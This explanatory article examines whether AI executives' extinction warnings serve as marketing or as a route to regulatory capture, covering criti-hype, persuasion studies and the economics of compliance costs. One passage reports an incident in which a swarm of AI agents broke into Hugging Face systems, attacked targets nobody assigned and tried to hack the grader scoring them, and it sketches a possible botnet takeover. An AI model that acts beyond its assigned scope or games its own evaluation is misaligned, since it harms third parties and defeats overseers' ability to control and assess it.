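# Catastrophic-risk warnings as a fundraising and lobbying strategy in the AI industry: the theory and the evidence

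## What AI companies have said about catastrophe, and what critics suspect

Since 2014, several founders and current heads of leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said publicly that the technology could kill very large numbers of people, perhaps everyone. They have kept building it with investors' money. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and whose chief executive has given some of the gravest warnings, completed the largest initial public offering in history. Critics have suspected for some time that the warnings and the fundraising are connected. *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), published in the Los Angeles Times on May 30, 2023, the day hundreds of executives and academics signed the best-known of these warnings, raised the question of whether it was a marketing ploy.

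Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that build them, called frontier developers, train them on vast amounts of data to write, answer questions, program and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks on their own. The most relevant developers here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI (called SpaceXAI in some recent reports). Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of institutions. Existential risk is a narrower term for the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A risk warning is a public statement by a company or its staff that the kind of AI it builds could cause catastrophe.

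### The warnings, 2014 to 2026

The earliest statements predate OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In August 2014 Musk, who then ran Tesla and SpaceX, tweeted that AI could be "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* recalled the tweet a few months later and noted that he was an investor in AI companies, including Vicarious. On October 24, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". He also said he increasingly favoured some regulatory oversight, maybe at the international level, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk*. His most colourful line supplied the headline for Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*.

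Sam Altman, then head of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, went further in 2015. In a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a system pursuing some goal might be indifferent to people and wipe them out to use the resources they live on, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without ill will. He added that, in his experience at a university AI laboratory, programs often reached their goals in ways nobody predicted. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. A later *Linkpost* on the forum LessWrong points out that Altman wrote this before OpenAI existed.

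In June 2015, Sam Altman told a conference audience that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", though people would build some great companies before that happened. It is hard to tell from print how much he was joking. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports the remark, and adds that Altman would have had President Obama spend perhaps $100 billion on AI safety research and had recently invested his own money in a company doing such work.

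In December 2015 Musk and Altman became co-chairs of OpenAI, a new organisation whose stated purpose was to develop AI for the benefit of all humanity and spread it as broadly and evenly as possible. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published within days by someone who took the danger of AI seriously, compared the plan to sending every household instructions for an atomic bomb so that no single country could monopolise the weapon.

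In March 2023 Musk and many others signed an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk followed on May 30. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, as well as Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, also signed. The centre, a non-profit, deliberately kept the text short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble explaining that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct text might open up discussion. Because the statement was so short, its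 signatories endorsed a priority without committing to any probability, date or policy.

Amodei has since become the most prolific of the executives who warn of catastrophe. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed a 38-page essay in which he predicted that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage unless governments and companies acted fast and well. On September 12, he published a shorter essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He says two developments convinced him.

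One is that, he writes, AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (models that act on computers by themselves) broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to follow if capabilities keep growing without safeguards. The harm in his example is mostly economic and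 far short of extinction.

By "pacing" Amodei does not mean a halt to training. He wants companies to take the time to make each generation of models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its competitors did.
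2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping regulation to serve the regulated industry instead of the public). He also says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

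Amodei's rivals answered within hours. Altman wrote that he agreed and that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Murphy (2026) reported their responses the same day in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* added that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's for data-centre capacity, and that Altman told Fortune that day that taking OpenAI public in 2026 would be "ill-advised" because of safety concerns.

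Altman's tone has changed since 2015 more than his stated position has. That year he blogged about why readers should fear machine intelligence, and called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to assume that the danger was remote. He now writes like the head of a large company. In the September posts collected in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he discusses evaluators, monitoring, shared standards and a federal framework, but does not mention extinction. Amodei has moved the other way. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and he compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

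By November, people who work on AI safety, most of them outside the companies, had become even more alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The magazine calls that timescale an outlier even among people who work on AI safety.

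### The companies that mostly do not warn

People in the AI industry disagree about catastrophic risk. The announcement of the 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction* named executives from Microsoft and Google among the signatories, "but notably not Meta". Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks talk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he says the biggest danger is a few owners controlling the systems through which people will get their information.

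Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter. Shortly before Amodei's September essay, he said that AI companies were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products, and asked what better way there was "to create demand than to create a problem". Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, responded to the essay by calling the proposed coordination "a cartel by any other name". Hassabis backed the essay's general direction. Satya Nadella of Microsoft partly agreed, backing the outside evaluators but insisting that no handful of firms should control the outcome.

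### Money and influence

Training frontier models costs enormous sums long before revenue from customers covers them, so developers raise money by selling shares. In venture funding, a private company sells shares to a fairly small number of professional investors at a negotiated price, and the investors hope to sell them later for more. The price implies a value for the whole company, called its valuation.

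In the United States, a company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator, before an initial public offering (IPO), in which it sells shares to the public and lists them on a stock exchange. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated November 17. Goel's *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* reports that the risks Anthropic disclosed to buyers in the filing include catastrophic or existential risks from advanced AI. The shares began trading two days later. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

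Lobbying means trying to persuade lawmakers and officials to pass, change or drop a rule. Companies do this by hiring specialists, meeting ministers and legislators, testifying at hearings and paying for campaigns. A public warning that comes with a proposal for legislation can serve the same purpose.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Most arguments about the warnings mix four separate questions: whether a warning is true, whether the speaker believes it, whether the speaker benefits from it, and whether the speaker gave it in order to benefit.

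On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei issued a message that mentioned the possible loss of control over powerful AI systems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he promised the company would take as long as necessary over training and release. The shares opened 34% above the offer price. The message cannot have helped raise the $81.3 billion, because the company had fixed the price the day before. Earlier warnings might have attracted investors or put them off, and only a comparison with what investors would have paid without those warnings could settle it.

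Even if the comparison showed a large gain, it would not prove that Amodei disbelieved what he said, since people often profit from opinions they sincerely hold. Nor would it show his purpose, which depends on whether he would have said the same thing if it had cost him money. It also would not settle whether AI systems can escape human control, because that depends on the systems themselves. Likewise, proof that he was sincere would not show that he was right or that his company didn't profit from what he said.

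Each question needs different evidence. Tests and incidents help show whether the warnings are true, but the developers hold much of the relevant information. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sent four researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded on November 5 that development there was going, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years. Few outsiders can check this because Anthropic withheld the most important data as proprietary. Evidence of belief comes from what people said before they had a stake and what they give up afterwards. Share prices and statutes are evidence of gain, but they can't prove motive. Purpose is the hardest to establish, yet accusations about it are the most confident, as when the technology investor David Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was "purely altruistic".

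Some commentators treat the companies' sincerity and their interests as separate questions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* observes that people take the developers' alarm either as a reason to believe in the danger or as a sign that the companies want relief from their own spending. The same distinction applies to reassurance. Nvidia sells chips to companies in the race, so Huang has an interest in its speed, but that does not make him wrong or insincere.

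There are five competing explanations for the warnings. The first is that they advertise the product, because a machine able to destroy humanity sounds like one worth buying or financing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, and Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), both make this argument. The second is that the warnings are a way to shape regulation so that it favours the largest developers over smaller competitors. The third, which Seymour also supports, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Alexander (2026) rejects these three explanations in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* and offers a fourth, that the warnings are sincere. He argues that the people giving them did so before they had companies to promote, and that experts without such ties are just as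 worried. The fifth is that the danger is real and the companies exploit it, gaining money and power from a threat they are helping to create.

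## The view that warnings advertise the product

People who think that risk warnings sell AI often call them criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word in a 2021 essay on how people criticise technology. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating what it calls Impossible AI, summarises his definition as criticism that both needs the hype about a technology and feeds it. The paper's example is software that is supposed to read people's emotions. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, a worry that makes sense only if the software works. Campaigners then turned lawmakers' attention to the harm the software actually does to people.

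Vinsel's term covers outsiders who believe a company's boasts and recast them as dangers. Others have since extended it to the companies themselves. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull the Plug, uses it for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of the critic's own technology. A Vice podcast with Vinsel as its guest made the commercial link explicit, claiming that people tell you AI could ruin us all "when they're selling something". The change of target matters because an outsider who repeats a company's inflated claims by accident may gain little, whereas a chief executive who does the same might raise money on the strength of them.

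The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna consider the warnings false as well as self-serving, since in their view language models understand nothing and a machine that goes rogue is a fantasy. Their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, refers to "end-of-days hype" around AI firms and compares chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toy. The version held by Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, is harder to refute because he accepts that the risks may be real. He says a warning can still be "*both* alarmist and advertising", whether or not anyone intends it.

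### How a warning could sell

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, described most of the mechanism in Undark in 2023, soon after the Statement on AI Risk. He argued that when AI scientists convince people that their work could end human existence, they also convince them that the work is important. "Doomsaying is great marketing," he wrote, although he thought most of the signatories were genuinely worried.

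Prasad argues in *Is there a '10%' chance AI kills us all* that customers who hear a technology might wipe out humanity will more easily believe that it can give medical advice as well as their doctor, write code as well as a programmer and plan their holiday. He also believes that the people giving the warnings are sincere. Seymour, writing in Jacobin, applies the argument to investors. In his account, insiders who talk of extinction are implying that their own work is maximally important and deserves unprecedented funding.

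A product's danger is weak evidence of its usefulness, because some dangers require little general ability. A virus can kill millions of people without being able to plan anything. An AI system that escaped its makers and outwitted everyone else would have to plan, persuade and program extremely well, but one that helped a terrorist make a pathogen might be good at little else. The gravest warnings also mostly concern future systems, while customers have to decide about this year's model. But advertising doesn't have to rely on valid inference, so a vague association between the product and enormous power may be enough.

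The claim that AI is powerful is also hard to check. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises set so far in an undefined future that nobody can verify them now, while attention and investment continue. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system able to do any intellectual task that a person can.) Hanna and Bender made a similar complaint about GPT-4, which was already on sale. OpenAI claimed that the model could solve problems absent from its training data, but nobody could test this because the company refused to share or even describe the data.

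That complaint now applies less to current systems than it once did. Outsiders know more about what these systems can do, partly because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and partly because METR's researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. But outsiders still cannot check forecasts of extinction. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* rejects the marketing theory, but it still calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and says that the percentages people attach to it only look like mathematics.

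When people can't check a claim, they rely on how much they trust the speaker, and someone who warns against his own product appears to speak against his own interest. Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg, bases her argument on this in *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times. She calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and argues that appearing candid lowers suspicion. Her best example is Altman, who in his twenties told a Wall Street Journal reporter all about the privacy risks of his first start-up's main product. Years later he told a Senate hearing that AI could "go quite wrong".

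Warnings carry more authority when they come from people who work in AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists hardly examined where such claims came from because they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. In the same article, Bender objects that news coverage treats insiders as experts, whether they promise wonders or disaster, and ignores their critics or labels them sceptics. Coxon, who had just given up his job, insisted that his warning was no marketing stunt, but on Serazio's account it could still serve as one.

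The last step in Calo's argument is fear of being left behind. The manager of a business, an agency or a school has a more immediate reason to worry about a competitor adopting AI first than about extinction. Hanna told KQED that AI hype is "effectively premised on fear of missing out". Vinsel had described the same pressure in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Don’t Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, writing that business leaders may feel they must invest early in a new technology to gain an advantage. Calo thinks governments reason this way too, because if AI is powerful enough to end the world, American policymakers will not want China to get it first.

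Clea Bourne, who studies the promotional industries at Goldsmiths in London, applies the argument to financial markets. Her *AI Hype* (2023) examined the part public relations plays in what she calls AI's doomsday machine. She has since pointed out that venture funding for AI fell steeply in early 2023, before the two open letters about AI risk, and that technology shares rallied after them. She quotes a market analyst's explanation that investors who think AI will take every job can hedge against it only by "owning the damn robots". This sequence fits her theory but is weak evidence for it, because ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier and investors had reason to buy technology shares whether or not anyone mentioned extinction.

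At least one paid AI advertisement has alluded to danger. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, described a commercial in which Anthropic presents itself as asking the "hard questions" about AI. This suggests that the company did not expect a hint of catastrophe to hurt its brand. But Serazio, who studied more than seventy recent AI commercials, reports themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. His examples show AI organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter and handling a eulogy. If fear were the industry's best pitch to consumers, its commercials would probably use it more.

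Altman has used the marketing theory against a competitor. In April 2026 he accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing over Claude Mythos, a model it had declined to make generally available. According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, he likened this to announcing that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it, then offering a shelter for $100 million to the customers you select. He is hardly neutral, and he granted that some safety concerns about such models are legitimate. But he has given such warnings himself, and he evidently thinks they can help sell a product.

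### What experiments on persuasion show

Olson supports her argument with psychological studies going back to the 1940s. She writes that they show that people, especially educated or sceptical people, find a case more persuasive if it admits its weaknesses.

The experiment that began this research gave a more mixed result. In early 1945 Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, psychologists working for the US Army, tested ways to persuade soldiers that the war against Japan would be long. Some men heard a radio talk that gave only reasons to expect a long war. Others heard a version that also mentioned reasons to expect a short one, and a control group heard neither. Overall, the two versions changed opinions about equally. The two-sided talk worked better on men who had disagreed beforehand and on high-school graduates, while the one-sided talk worked better on men who already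 agreed and on the less educated.

In 1999, Daniel O'Keefe pooled the results of many such experiments and found that a message that raises an objection and rebuts it persuades better than a one-sided message, while one that raises the objection without rebutting it tends to persuade slightly worse. Advertisements were a partial exception, because an unanswered flaw made them more credible but no more persuasive. This research therefore gives some support to the idea that a company can win people over by saying "this could kill everyone, and we know how to build it safely", but much less to the idea that the warning alone would do so.

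An experiment on ice cream is a closer parallel to the inference from danger to power. In 1992 Cornelia Pechmann compared advertisements that claimed only a rich taste with ones that also admitted to a lot of calories. The admission helped, and her explanation was that people expect rich ice cream to be high in calories, so admitting the calories makes the claim of richness more believable. Buyers might link danger and capability in the same way.

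The other finding often cited in this argument comes from a 1996 study of warning labels. Brad Bushman and Angela Stack gave students descriptions of films and television programmes, some with a warning about violent content, and asked how much they wanted to watch them. The warnings increased interest in the violent ones. Bushman and Stack called this the forbidden-fruit effect, as opposed to the tainted-fruit effect that the labels' designers had hoped for.

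These results, especially those on labels, probably don't carry over very far to a claim about extinction. A student who picks a violent film risks only an unpleasant evening and may want exactly what the label warns about, but people who buy office software don't want the danger that an extinction warning describes.

The advertising studies are limited in a different way. They involved small, familiar flaws that affected only the buyer, and they measured opinions soon afterwards, whereas a business signs a contract after months of trials. A warning on a medicine gives the patient a reason to refuse it, but a single customer who refuses a chatbot does almost nothing to prevent human extinction. The customer can therefore believe the warning, take it as evidence that the product is powerful and buy it anyway, which favours the marketing theory.

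Nobody seems to have published a direct test, so the central step of the theory still rests on analogy. A test would be easy enough to run. Researchers could show an extinction warning to some buyers and not to others, then ask them all how capable they think the product is and what they would pay for it.

### Does the pitch repel the public?

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks AI companies are terrible at selling their product. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), he imagines a door-to-door salesman offering a microwave that cooks perfectly but would leave its owners unable to work again and has a 2 to 25 per cent chance of destroying the human race. Smith writes that he would show the salesman out and call the FBI.

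Smith is less critical of the extinction warnings than his title suggests. He thinks the fears are sincere, and he saves his harsher criticism for the companies' talk of making workers obsolete. He calls the extinction half of the message "the less insane part" because it amounts to a claim that one company's AI is less likely to kill you, and that regulation can reduce the danger further. He expects the public to respond well to this. The message is still a sales pitch, but it promotes one company over its rivals rather than AI in general.

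Public opinion has nonetheless moved against the industry. In a Quinnipiac poll released in March 2026 and cited by The State of AI, 55% of Americans thought that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. The site's explanation is that the campaign backfired by convincing people that AI was both powerful and threatening. The poll can't establish this, because its question was about daily life, where people may have been thinking of jobs, scams or schoolwork, and its results didn't separate those who had heard the extinction warnings from those who hadn't.

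Big Technology makes the commercial objection more directly, calling the September warnings "a massive failure" as marketing. Politicians had used them to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares. Yet the warnings did not keep investors away from Anthropic's share sale two months later.

Defenders of the marketing theory reply that the public was never the audience. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue agents and civilisational disaster win press coverage and impress potential investors. A few thousand fund managers and corporate technology chiefs can finance an AI company that most voters dislike, and they have more reason than most voters to fear missing out. This is a fair answer to the polls but a weaker one to Big Technology's point, because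 angry voters can still get data centres blocked, and investors know that.

The reply also risks making the theory impossible to refute, if its defenders can point to another audience whenever the warnings put one off. A better test is which companies issue warnings. If talk of extinction raised demand for AI in general, Nvidia would profit as much as anyone, since it sells chips to the whole industry. Yet Huang disparages the warnings, and Meta and Cohere have mostly avoided them. Their reluctance fits better with Smith's reading that a warning may help a company that has made safety part of its brand, while its competitors see little benefit in it.

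## The view that warnings are a way to write the rules

A warning that does little for sales may still help large AI developers if lawmakers in Washington respond with a rule that only large developers can afford to follow, leaving them with fewer competitors. Critics call this regulatory capture. Most of the people who press this charge hardest invest in AI or build it, so they have a stake in the answer too.

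### The charge and the people who make it

On June 6, 2023, a week after the Statement on AI Risk, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, the version of this argument that others still borrow from. He sorted the people who want to regulate AI into "Baptists", who sincerely think it could destroy society, and "Bootleggers", chief executives who would make more money if regulation shielded them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He wrote that the Baptists supply the moral case for regulation and the Bootleggers get the law they wanted.

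His evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it to rein in banks that were too big to fail, and the same banks are now much larger. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because several of those banks had bought failing rivals in 2008, two years before the act, and the act put its heaviest requirements on the largest banks. A month later he said on a podcast that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" in AI. When Fortune (2023) reported the remark, his firm declined to give examples of the companies he meant.

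In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He was most worried about a requirement to get a licence before building a large model. Geoffrey Hinton answered on X that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, which was hard to explain as corporate lobbying. Ng replied that he didn't doubt Hinton's sincerity but thought the argument was still harmful.

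In a post on X addressed to the physicist Max Tegmark, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry" and said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition. LeCun worked at the time for Meta, which gave away its Llama models and had more to lose than most companies from limits on doing so.

David Sacks made this charge while he was the White House's adviser on AI. On October 14, 2025, he wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. He was responding to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

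Clark had just published a speech in his newsletter (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 431*). In it, he compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that the creatures are real, and he called himself "deeply afraid". Very little of the speech is about regulation, though it set off a row on the subject. Clark wanted the public to demand that companies publish what they know about jobs, mental health and misaligned systems (ones whose goals differ from their makers'). Near the end, in the passage that best supports Sacks's view, Clark says that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" and that people like him should have policy ideas ready for it.

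Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a long rebuttal a week later. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company, in which his venture firm had invested (Fortune, 2025).

By the summer of 2026 the argument had moved from state laws to a federal regulator. In July, Axios reported Clark's claim that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. Hassabis had suggested a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision, and Amodei supported the idea. Sacks, who had by then left the White House, called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. *David Sacks says Anthropic's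 Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) summarised the objection that models would wait in long lines for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, pulled ahead. Sacks also said that calling such a body self-regulatory was a "total fig leaf" for a new government agency, and that it would end in "pure regulatory capture". The partisan site Freedom Bunker quotes these remarks.

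Sacks complains that a regulator would hobble the whole American industry, and that Anthropic wants one because it would profit. These complaints are in some tension, because a company in the industry would profit from being hobbled only if its rivals suffered more. Economists worked out when that happens long before the current concern about AI.

### How a firm can profit from a rule that binds it

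George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and benefits from it, contrary to the common assumption that governments impose it on unwilling industries. The paper lists four things an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, measures that hold back substitutes for its product or support products used alongside it, and fixed prices.

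It can get them because each company gains far more from a rule than each consumer loses. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers a dollar each and gives ten companies $10 million each. A consumer has little reason to fight over a dollar, but a company could spend a few million dollars to keep the rule and still come out ahead. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Limits were laxer in states with many farm lorries, and in states where railways had less to fear from road haulage because their freight travelled long distances. The limits seemed to reflect political influence more than what the roads could bear.

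AI fits only half of Stigler's theory. The frontier developers are few, rich and well organised, as the theory requires of the winners. But in the theory, the losers are scattered consumers who each have little at stake, whereas the likely losers from strict AI regulation include Nvidia, Meta and the large venture funds. Andreessen's firm, a16z, has its own political programme, which it says it built to give new companies a chance to compete. Stigler's reasoning also applies to this programme, since firms can lobby against rules when they would profit from having none.

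Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained the competitive side in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Until then, economists studying how a dominant firm might drive out competitors had mostly considered predatory pricing, in which the firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. This strategy is expensive and may fail. Salop and Scheffman pointed out that raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival survives, because a rival with higher costs sells less or charges more.

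The dominant firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs as well as its rivals'. If the rule raises the price the firm can get for its present output by more than it raises the firm's average cost, the firm earns more on each unit it sells. Oliver Williamson had analysed a case of this kind in 1968, in which mechanised coal companies had reason to accept high union wages because those wages raised costs more for rivals that used more labour.

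### Bootleggers and Baptists

Andreessen took his labels from Bruce Yandle, an economist who had spent years reviewing federal regulations, but he set the story in the national Prohibition of the 1920s. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) was about laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support them because they think drinking on the Sabbath is wrong. Bootleggers support them because they have no legal competition that day. Politicians can pass the law in the Baptists' name and please both groups. Yandle thought that regulation with both kinds of supporter tended to last.

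The theory doesn't require anyone to lie. The Baptists are sincere, may never have met a bootlegger, and may be right about drink, and the bootleggers don't need to say anything. So the theory explains how a sincere warning can produce a law that enriches somebody, and evidence that Hinton or Bengio is sincere doesn't refute it. Andreessen partly accepts this when he says that the Baptists would pass a polygraph test, but he then describes professional AI safety researchers as bootleggers because they earn a salary. By that definition, almost anyone with a job in a field would be a bootlegger, including the people venture firms pay to argue against regulation.

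Yandle's two groups were separate people, whereas Amodei both gives the warnings and runs a company that the resulting law would affect. The economics allows one company to play both parts. A brewer, for example, could sincerely disapprove of spirits and also profit from a ban on them. But other people can then no longer judge the moral case by asking whether its advocate has something to sell. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the combination can't work because Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

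That puts it too strongly if it means that the two motives never favour the same rule. They often will, and then the rule reveals nothing about which motive produced it. The informative cases are the ones where they diverge. Legal liability looks like one. The columnist Erick Erickson argued in September, in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), that Amodei had asked for audits, whose cost a large company absorbs easily, while keeping quiet about liability for harm, which grows with what a product does and would cost Anthropic far more. (Erickson told his readers that Claude had written the column with only a few edits from him.)

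It was a reasonable test, and Amodei answered it two months later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. He also opposed broad preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. A company that only wanted shelter would be unlikely to take these positions. Sacks responded that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious" and that Anthropic's lobbyists were pushing for something different from what its chief executive wrote, a claim that only the company's lobbying record can settle.

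### What a compliance cost does, with and without an exemption

The effects of a rule depend heavily on its wording, as an invented example shows. Suppose a new law requires every AI developer to run tests, write reports and hire auditors, which costs each one $20 million a year whatever its size. One firm has revenue of $10 billion, a growing challenger has $600 million, and a small rival has $100 million.

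| Invented firm | Annual revenue | Cost if everyone pays | Cost with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $10 billion | $20 million (0.2%) | $20 million (0.2%) |
| Growing challenger | $600 million | $20 million (3.3%) | $20 million (3.3%) |
| Small rival | $100 million | $20 million (20%) | nothing |

If everyone pays, the small rival loses a fifth of its revenue and may well close. The large developer also loses $20 million, and it doesn't recover the money unless a competitor leaves the market. A fixed cost doesn't make each extra sale more expensive, so the remaining firms have no immediate reason to raise their prices. Suppose the small rival closes, half of its customers' spending moves to the large developer, and the large developer keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar after the cost of serving them. It gains $30 million and pays $20 million, for a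 net gain of $10 million. It would break even if a third of the spending moved to it. If ten such rivals closed, its net gain would be $280 million.

If the law exempts every firm with revenue below $500 million, the small rival pays nothing for the tests and has no reason to close. The large developer is $20 million worse off, so the same tests now slightly favour the rival instead.

A licence or approval that every developer must obtain before release resembles the first version, and it is the design Ng and Sacks attack. Delay also acts like a fixed cost. A start-up that spends $10 million a month loses $30 million if it waits three months for approval, while an established company can keep selling its existing model.

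The second version resembles SB 53, the California law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported. In his August post on X, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. As an example, he said that SB 53 completely exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. This slightly overstates the exemption, because the law places some lighter duties on anyone who trains a model with enough computing power, but its main burdens do fall on the largest developers. He added that the federal testing Anthropic wants would be stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones.

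An exemption doesn't protect the challenger in the middle row, which starts to bear the cost just as it grows large enough to matter. As a share of revenue, that cost is more than sixteen times what the large developer pays. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made a related point about Amodei's November proposals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports him saying that rules aimed only at companies with armies of lawyers let those companies write the rules and "close the club behind them". He also noted that Amodei writes at length about making AI systems behave but never discusses how to do the same for the officials who regulate them.

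But $20 million is a small sum for a company that trains frontier models, because the computing power alone costs far more. That expense keeps newcomers out whether or not they must also file a safety report. Amodei likewise argues in his August post that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation. Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, concedes that big restaurant chains find food-safety rules easier to follow than small ones do, but replies that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. His analogy is less reassuring because a frontier developer costs far more to start than a restaurant.

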